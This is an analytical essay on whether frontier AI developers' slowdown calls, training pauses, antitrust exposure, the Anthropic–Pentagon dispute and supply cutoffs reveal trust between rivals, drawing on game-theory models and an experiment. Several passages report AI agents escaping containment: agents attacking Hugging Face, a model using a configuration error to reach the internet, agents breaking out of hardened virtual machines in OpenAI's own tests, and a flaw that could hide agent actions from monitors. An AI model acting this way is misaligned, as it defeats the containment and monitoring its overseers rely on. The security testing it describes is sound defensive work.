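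## Does slowing down, or calling for a joint slowdown, show trust?

A developer that slows its own research gives competitors time to gain on it, which is a larger sacrifice than supporting a law that binds everyone. How much a developer reveals about its trust in rivals depends on whether it has called for a slower pace, offered to slow down if others do, or slowed down already. A call requires almost no sacrifice and leaves the developer free to carry on. A conditional offer, such as "we will delay our next model by six weeks if you do", commits the developer once a rival accepts, so a developer that makes the offer sincerely must expect the rival to keep its side. A developer that slows down alone makes a real sacrifice, but it doesn't need to trust anyone, because its slowdown doesn't depend on what others do.

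### What do the calls commit anyone to?

In July 2026 employees of frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version has 1,171 names, and by mid-September there were 1,386. The signatories warn that automated research could push AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace. These tools would make it possible to slow down later, but the signatories do not call for a slowdown now.

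The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The statement is addressed to a government, so any of them could sign it and keep racing without breaking a promise. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved, which would require more of them than the statement does.

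By September Amodei wanted an actual slowdown. He argues that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. But he says pacing means taking only enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm it, rather than halting training.

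Several rivals agreed within days, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* recounts. Their statements commit them to very little:

| Statement | What it supports | What it binds the speaker to |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, July | Government help with tools for pacing | Nothing |
| Amodei's first step | Embedded evaluators at every frontier developer | Anthropic will have them |
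| Amodei's second step | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies | Nothing until the companies agree |
| Amodei's third step | Coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible | Nothing |
| Altman, 12 and 13 September | A slower pace, and work on safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption | OpenAI will have embedded evaluators |
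| Musk and Hassabis | A slower pace | Nothing |

The only firm promises in these statements concern evaluators. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed independent auditors and mechanisms to make the plan "more than just talk", but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the frontier. Zuckerberg didn't endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models, since nobody will buy a dangerous product. He said a carmaker that won't sell a faster car until it is safe is different from one that gives up building better cars.

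Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its share listing when Amodei made his call. A slowdown that holds everyone to the same pace preserves the leader's lead, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that is behind may also welcome a joint slowdown if it expects the leader to slow down more. These incentives don't make Amodei insincere, but a leader would show more trust by offering terms that narrowed its own lead.

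### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed down twice because its agents had got out of control. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning and work on its Astra model, and slowed its broader development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users.

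In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This second pause therefore lasted at most a month.

OpenAI used the time to strengthen its containment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and evaluation. The company tested them by having its own agents try to break out. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws the agents found.

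In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this claim when The Straits Times reported it.

Almost any developer would stop training after its models had broken out, because another escape could bring lawsuits, new laws and a loss of customers. Continuing would therefore have revealed more about OpenAI than pausing did. The pauses suggest that OpenAI feared another escape more than losing a few weeks to its competitors. But it resumed when it judged its defences ready, without waiting for a matching concession from its rivals, so the decision required no trust in them.

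There is also little sign that Anthropic slowed down when OpenAI did. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before covers a period that includes OpenAI's September pause. A short halt might not show up in an estimate for the whole period, but the estimate does not suggest that Anthropic was waiting for OpenAI.

Anthropic later announced a delay of its own. In a 30 November post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. He presented the delay as a step that might be useful to others, and also proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Hot Air, which is hostile to Anthropic, considers the proposed rules self-serving because they would rely on organisations with close ties to the company.

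Amodei's announcement doesn't attribute the delay to a single incident, so the delay is somewhat better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses. At twice the earlier rate of progress, six weeks of lost research would mean as much lost progress as twelve weeks did before. But a pretraining delay need not stop all research, because staff can keep improving existing models. It is also unclear how much rivals gained. Anthropic gave security and alignment as its reasons, but a company that wanted a better product might have chosen the same delay.

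Other evidence suggests that Anthropic still intends to lead. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, among them delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. A developer that believes safety requires being first will find it hard to let a rival overtake it, even if it has no ill will toward the rival. However, thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also accepts that a company can raise the industry's standards from second place.

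### How two selfish firms can slow down together

A shared fear of disaster can be enough to make competitors slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

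While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because existing models remain above the threshold until safety catches up. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

In the simplest version, disaster strikes at a constant rate λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold. Two firms that race together advance faster by 1 − *g*, which adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth rate of each one's profits. A leader that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival races on regardless. These two amounts mark the limits of three regions:

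| Disaster rate λ | With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5 | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The firms have settled into a pattern when neither would gain by changing its own behaviour. In the first region, each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does, so joint pacing cannot last. In the third region, constant racing breaks down because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

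The middle region resembles the stag hunt. With a disaster rate of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, a firm that starts level with its rival at the threshold gets 0.4 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race, measured relative to its current rate of profit. Both firms prefer mutual pacing, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leader that slowed until such a rival caught up and then resumed racing would get 0.340 instead of 0.345. The same two firms could therefore race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

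The threat of a renewed race can sustain a joint slowdown without trust. Each firm goes slowly as long as the other does, and if either speeds up, both race forever after. When this threat makes cheating unprofitable, neither firm has to believe that its rival would pass up a profitable chance to cheat.

The firms also don't have to mind each other's success less in order to slow down together. In the model, β measures how much a rival's progress harms a firm. Raising β from 1 to 1.8 lowers the first limit from 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves the second at 1, so pacing becomes possible at much lower levels of danger. When each firm's gains are largely the other's losses, the two gain little by racing together. Firms that lose more from each other's progress can therefore have more reason to slow down jointly, provided that each can see what the other is doing.

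Faster safety research also favours pacing, because the firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. When *g* is 0.8, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

The leader's position in the model differs from the one Amodei describes. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower races until it catches up, and a leader that accommodates it gives up its whole lead. In the model, a firm with no goodwill does this to avoid disaster, though it would look like generosity towards a rival.

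Real developers have a harder problem than the two firms in the model. They disagree about how dangerous their AI systems are, whereas the two firms know exactly where the threshold is. There are also more than two real developers, and one that kept racing could expose all the others to disaster. The model also assumes that a disaster ruins both firms. If it ruined only the firm that caused it, the other would have less reason to slow down.

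### Why hidden models make pacing harder

A developer usually has stronger models inside the company than it has released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between when a firm develops a model and when that model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival. A firm that breaks the arrangement can race for the whole lag before its rival notices, and by then the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close by racing too.

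Their formula gives these values for the same two firms, again with a disaster rate of 0.9:

| Lag before the rival sees a new model | Value of racing in secret | Value of pacing | Does pacing last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.345 | 0.400 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.400 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 | No |

Pacing breaks down once the lag exceeds about 0.61 time units in the model, but the lag matters only when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low, the firms race even when they can see everything, and if it is high enough, they can sustain pacing however long the lag.

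Embedded assessors could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release, and measurements such as OpenAI's perplexity series might give developers something to compare. This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors' finding that a race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. One reason is that each team in their model moves only once, so it can't respond when a rival speeds up. Openness is more useful when developers can react to what they see.

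A developer that lets rivals see its internal progress has less to gain from cheating on a joint slowdown. Even a selfish developer may share this information to keep a valuable slowdown going. If a developer refuses to share it, rivals learn little about its attitude to them, because it may be protecting trade secrets.

### A broker for deals between rivals

Kapelko proposes a different way to reduce the danger of a race, in which a voluntary broker, or matchmaker, arranges deals between developers. The deals concern shared resources, not promises to slow down. The mechanism works in four steps:

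1. The broker finds two developers with something useful to share, such as computing power, data or design discoveries that don't conflict.
2. It settles the terms and checks that both keep to them. The deal makes both companies more valuable, and they split the gain equally.
3. It charges a fee equal to the extra damage that society should expect because the deal speeds up AI. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax.
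4. It spends the fees on alignment research, so that developers learn faster how to make AI safe.

The purpose is to eliminate what Kapelko, following an earlier model, calls the Suicide Region, where competition drives developers to release AI even though they should expect to lose by doing so. Suppose a deal between two companies is worth 10 in total, a broker charges 4 to arrange it, and arranging it themselves would cost the companies 12. If they split the value and costs equally, each gains 3 through the broker but would lose 1 by dealing directly, so both use the broker.

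Once they have met, the two companies could avoid the fee by dealing directly next time. The broker would exclude any company it caught doing so, which deters them if they expect enough profitable deals in the future. Kapelko thinks this is likely because there are so few frontier developers.

The larger weakness is that some alignment research also makes models more capable. If too much of the money ends up improving capabilities, the fund speeds up the race it is meant to make safer, and Kapelko proves that arranging more deals then doesn't help. When safety research starts out slow, doubling the number of deals shortens the wait for safety by only about 29%, so the broker has to start long before the leading developer is ready to release dangerous AI. A sudden breakthrough could still come first. The broker would also have to estimate the expected damage to set the fee, and every developer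 would want a low estimate.

A developer would join a broker because the deals are profitable, so joining would show no more goodwill than signing any other profitable contract. A broker could reveal more about goodwill if it also handled conditional offers to slow down. Each developer could tell the broker in confidence how long it would delay a model and which rivals would have to do the same, and the broker would announce only offers that matched. This would protect a developer from slowing down alone, but rivals would learn nothing from unmatched offers.

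### What may competitors lawfully agree?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors to reduce output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that opponents could describe a pacing agreement as an agreement to reduce output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects some joint research, would cover such an agreement only in part.

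For exchanges of information, the main guide is a policy statement on cybersecurity that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2014. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the position is roughly this:

| Subject | Position under the 2014 statement |
|---|---|
| Technical details of threats and defences | Unlikely to raise concerns if companies design the exchange properly |
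| Pace of development, capabilities and release dates | The statement does not necessarily settle the matter |
| Prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans | Competitively sensitive, and outside what the statement covers |

The 2014 statement is therefore least helpful on the subjects that matter most for a joint slowdown. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 7 October 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

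Officials have mostly been sceptical. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. His department is reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a specific plan in advance.

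Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat a slowdown. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that developers' own statements had made their position harder to defend, because economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He thinks they should have stressed joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, says an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output and is lawful.

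The European Commission fined carmakers that had worked together on cleaner engines about $1 billion for agreeing not to go beyond what the law required. By analogy, AI developers would run less legal risk by agreeing on minimum precautions that each was free to exceed than by agreeing to do no more than a common standard required.

Even the public calls for a slowdown have led to a lawsuit. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have brought a proposed class action against the companies that make these products. The subscribers allege that the companies agreed to slow down, that their coordination began with the July statement, and that the agreement makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They accept that AI needs to slow down for safety, but object to companies deciding this privately.

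Signing a slowdown agreement carries legal risk, but that risk alone does not separate friendly developers from hostile ones. As with sunk costs, a developer that plans to exploit its rivals' restraint would accept at least as much legal risk as an honest one. The commitment is also weaker if the agreement is unlawful, because a court would not enforce it against a developer that broke it.

Signing such an agreement could still show some trust. The Justice Department offers leniency to the first member of a cartel that confesses, so every signer would have to believe that the others would not report the agreement. A government waiver would remove that risk, so signing would reveal less about trust. But the waiver would also let the developers write penalties into the agreement that a court might enforce, so a developer could rely on a competitor it still distrusted.

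## How can less enmity be told apart from better reputation and shared interest?

A developer that helps a rival, or slows down alongside it, may do so for any of three reasons. It may mind the rival's success less than it used to, it may want to look good to customers, or it may fear a disaster that would hurt both companies. A single act usually fits all three explanations, so to tell them apart an observer has to see how the developer behaves when no one is watching, when the shared threat is gone, or when the rival has more to gain.

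### What each explanation predicts

A developer's net gain from helping a rival can be written as

*R* + *S* − *c* − *eg*,

where *R* is the gain in reputation, *S* is the developer's own benefit from reducing a common threat, *c* is the direct cost of helping, *g* is the rival's gain and *e* is the developer's enmity. Low enmity removes a reason not to help, but it doesn't provide a reason to help. Even a developer with no enmity needs enough *R* or *S* to cover its costs. Less enmity therefore shows most clearly when a developer helps for a small reward although its rival gains a great deal.

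In an invented example, helping costs 1 and is worth 4 to the rival. The first developer has an enmity of 0.1 and gets moderate rewards of both kinds, 2 in reputation and 2 from reducing the threat. The other two have an enmity of 0.75 and a single large reward of 5, one from reputation and the other from reducing the threat. Their net gains are:

| Situation | Less enmity | Reputation | Common threat |
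|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody watches | 0.6 | −4 | 1 |
| The common threat passes | 0.6 | 1 | −4 |
| The stakes rise, and help is worth 10 to the rival | 2 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| The rival is in trouble: help is worth 10, and the helper gives up business worth 1.5 | 0.5 | −5 | −5 |

All three developers help at first, but only the one with little enmity helps in every row. The one that wants a good reputation stops when nobody will find out, and the one that fears a common threat stops when the threat has passed. Both also stop when the rival would gain much more or is in trouble, because a hostile developer would rather take a struggling rival's customers than help it.

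The test is harder to apply when the rival's trouble could spread, because the shared interest then grows along with the stakes. If *S* rises from 5 to 12 in the last row, the third developer gains 2 by helping, although it is as hostile as before. A hostile developer may also have large rewards from both reputation and shared interest. It would then keep helping after losing either one, so the observer needs a case in which both are small.

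Outsiders also rarely learn what a developer does in private, except through leaks and court papers. A rival that receives private help knows about it, so it can often apply this test when journalists cannot.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

Trust is easier to observe than enmity if it changes how often a developer checks on its rival. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) object that game models often treat trust and cooperation as the same thing, and define trust as reduced monitoring instead. In their model, two players meet repeatedly, and checking whether the other has just cooperated lowers a player's payoff. A player using tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, takes this loss in every round.

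A player using the trusting strategy starts with tit-for-tat. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its uncooperative ones by a set margin (three in the main examples), the player cooperates in most rounds without checking the partner's move. If an occasional check reveals cheating, the player returns to tit-for-tat permanently. The model also includes an exploiter that cooperates until it has earned this trust and then always cheats.

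With a game of 50 rounds, their formula implies the following for the 47 rounds after trust begins:

| How often the trusting player checks | Checks on an honest partner | Rounds an exploiter cheats before a check reveals it or the game ends |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 47 | 1 |
| One round in four | About 12 | 4 |
| One round in 25 | About 2 | 21 |

Perret and colleagues simulated a population in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. The trusting strategy became common in several types of game, despite the exploiters. It raised cooperation most when the temptation to cheat was strong, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt it added almost nothing when nobody made mistakes, because players who always cooperated did well without losing payoff to checks. So players can cooperate a lot with little trust in this sense.

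When players occasionally made mistakes, trust helped in the stag hunt too. Two tit-for-tat players can fall into lasting retaliation after one mistake, whereas a trusting player overlooks mistakes made when it isn't checking. In the model, players can't adjust how often they check or regain lost trust, though both matter to companies.

Between developers, reduced monitoring could mean accepting a rival's test report without repeating the tests, or asking an outside assessor to verify every third training run instead of every one. The relevant measure is how often a developer checks that a rival has kept a promise. Studying a rival's products to compete with them doesn't count, since developers will do that however much they trust each other.

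By this measure, little trust can be observed so far, because a developer must monitor a rival before it can monitor it less. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and have not published a second round. They later negotiated over one, so they had apparently not decided that checking was unnecessary, even though a mechanical reading would count the lack of a published second round as a drop in monitoring after a satisfactory result.

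A developer may also check on a rival less because checks have become more expensive, an outside assessor has taken over the work, or the rival has fallen too far behind to matter. Reduced monitoring is better evidence of trust if the rival's gain from cheating has risen. Even then it isn't evidence of low enmity, since a developer can stop checking on a rival it resents if a breach would ruin that rival.

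### Does position in the race explain more than attitude?

An observer may also mistake a developer's position in the race for its attitude. A company that is behind may cut corners to catch up, while the leader has more room to be careful and generous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies such behaviour in pairs of people recruited online to play competing technology companies. Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment.

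In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player more that round: 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game, and the player in front then won a prize of 100. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might have a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

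Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that players with more taste for risk would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other groups, by about a third of a standard deviation, although one passage in the paper gives the opposite direction.

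The findings about position come from analyses that they had not planned in advance. They fitted several statistical models, three of which imply these changes in the odds of an Unsafe choice by a player who had just chosen Safe:

| What had happened | Main model | Main model without the player's first choice | Model planned in advance for risk attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent had just chosen Unsafe | × 1.84 (p = 0.002) | × 1.90 (p = 0.001) | × 1.33 (p = 0.057) |
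| The player was one step further ahead, and the opponent had also chosen Safe | × 0.74 (p = 0.048) | × 0.79 (p = 0.113) | × 0.75 (p = 0.064) |

The effect of position is therefore fragile, since it is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level in only one of the three models. It also changes direction in the main model after the player's own Unsafe choice, when each step ahead raises the odds of another Unsafe choice by about a fifth. The paper's title overstates these results. The opponent's last move is the better predictor, but its effect is also smaller in the third model, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the associations don't establish a cause.

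The experiment measured players' attitudes to risk but not to their opponents, so it can't settle whether position matters more than enmity. The players were strangers with no feud, yet they often chose Unsafe, which the payoffs rewarded in every round. This suggests that careless development doesn't require hostility, although real AI companies have far more at stake and a real disaster could also harm people outside the race.

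If a developer that has fallen behind drops a safeguard, a rival should hesitate to treat this as hostility. A leader's generosity is likewise weak evidence of goodwill. The leader's behaviour after losing the lead would be better evidence.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic's rivals had to decide how to respond to its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had been the first AI company cleared to work on the military's classified systems, under a contract worth up to $200 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use of Claude, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act or to label it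 a supply-chain risk.

On the morning of 27 February, Altman said publicly that he didn't think the Pentagon should threaten companies with that act, and that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. He had already begun his own talks with the Pentagon, the day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. In those talks he argued against the supply-chain label, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

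Hegseth announced the label that day, and OpenAI announced a contract for classified work within hours. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company had asked the Pentagon to offer all AI developers the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", subject to restrictions on surveillance and weapons that OpenAI considered stronger than those in Anthropic's earlier contract. Nolan's *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (2026) reports that, after criticism, OpenAI negotiated tighter wording on surveillance and conceded that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic".

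Employees of the rival companies went further than their employers. In an open letter, they urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to jointly refuse the Pentagon's demands. The letter warned that officials were dividing the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (Reece, 2026, *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*). Nearly 900 people eventually signed it (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). When Anthropic sued in March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a supporting brief in a personal capacity. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over her company's contract.

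The three explanations fit these acts to different degrees:

| Act | Less enmity | Reputation | Shared interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman backs Anthropic's limits in public | Fits | Fits well, since his staff were signing the letter | Fits well, since OpenAI also had a military contract |
| Altman tells officials not to use the label | Fits well, since the label hurt a competitor | Fits partly, since OpenAI soon publicised its position | Fits well, since officials could use the label on others |
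| OpenAI asks for the same terms for all | Fits weakly | Fits well | Fits |
| OpenAI takes the contract | Counts against it, but not strongly | Doesn't fit, given the backlash | Doesn't fit a common front |
| Employees sign the letter | Fits, but only for the signers | Fits partly | Fits well |
| Employees file the brief | Fits, but only for the signers | Fits partly | Fits well |

Altman's argument against the label is the best evidence of low enmity, because a hostile competitor would have been glad to see the Pentagon use it against Anthropic. Anthropic's executives said the label could cost the company billions of dollars, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). But a selfish developer would also have had good reason to object, because the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company, and OpenAI could face the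 same treatment if it later quarrelled with the Pentagon.

OpenAI's request that the Pentagon offer Anthropic equal terms was less generous than it seems, because those terms were built around a clause allowing any lawful use, which Anthropic had just refused. OpenAI would have given up more by asking the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's own wording, or by refusing to sign until Hegseth withdrew the label.

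OpenAI weakened Anthropic's position by taking the contract, which gave the Pentagon a replacement. OPB had pointed out that Altman's public stance could make Anthropic harder to replace, and he gave up that leverage by signing. Still, a developer with no enmity might have signed for the revenue, or because it believed the armed forces needed good AI. OpenAI says it also wanted to calm the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that OpenAI declined to say whether its services would replace Anthropic's work.

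OpenAI can't have signed mainly for the sake of its reputation, unless it badly misjudged the public. The Decoder reports that users pushed Claude above ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. Anthropic's refusal did improve its reputation. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials suspected Amodei had written his public statement partly for his own staff and for engineers at rival companies.

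The employees' acts are evidence about the employees. In their brief, they warned that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness in AI, which is an argument from shared interest. Kalinowski gave up the most, but she objected to surveillance, autonomous weapons and the speed of OpenAI's decision, and she could have resigned for those reasons even if she disliked Anthropic.

Anthropic's attitude to OpenAI is easier to read. Within hours of the contract, Amodei sent his staff a hostile memo that called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Altman's statements "straight up lies". He did not write it for publication, so it comes close to the case in which nobody watches. But he knew that a message to a whole company might leak, and he was writing on a very bad day. After it leaked, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* and said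 that the memo didn't reflect his considered views. He had good reason to apologise in public, though, whatever he thought of Altman.

The dispute has lasted long enough to test whether support for Anthropic would continue. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally in punishing Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its work, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Support from OpenAI as a company would be more informative now than in February, because OpenAI has a military contract to protect and the employees' letter is no longer in the news.

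### When a developer stops supplying a rival

Developers also sell their models to companies that make coding tools, and they have cut off supply, or threatened to, when a rival was about to buy the customer. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the coding company. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic had limited computing power and preferred to serve lasting customers. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access after another company bought it.

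A shortage of computing power can explain why Anthropic dropped a customer, but Kaplan's remark about OpenAI explains why that customer was Windsurf. The choice is consistent with enmity, but also with ordinary caution, because a rival that owns the customer can study how the model performs and collect its outputs.

OpenAI's treatment of Cursor, another coding tool, helps to separate distrust from enmity. SpaceX, which also owns the developer of Grok, bought Cursor in 2026. On 28 August OpenAI said it planned to end Cursor's access to its models because of the purchase, and proposed 12 November as the date. It later agreed to keep supplying SpaceX's coding tool, by then reported as Grok Build, after obtaining stronger protections for its models' outputs. Those protections make copying harder, but SpaceX still gains from selling a better tool. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to deny SpaceX that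 gain, the protections would not have changed its mind. Distrust therefore explains the episode better than enmity does, though OpenAI also earns money from supplying the tool.

### Observations that would count for less enmity

Five observations would be better evidence than anything in the record so far, although each has another possible explanation:

- **A developer privately helps a rival out of trouble that could not spread to itself.** It may expect a favour in return.
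- **A developer turns down a contract that a rival lost by keeping a safety rule.** It may fear losing its own staff, as OpenAI lost Kalinowski.
- **Help continues after the common threat has passed and the press has lost interest.** Ending an arrangement can take more effort than keeping it, and the threat may return.
- **A developer checks a rival's promises less often although the rival could now gain more by breaking them.** This shows trust, which can coexist with resentment.
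- **A developer treats its rivals as generously after losing the lead as before.** It may expect to regain the lead soon, or be hoping for generosity from the new leader.
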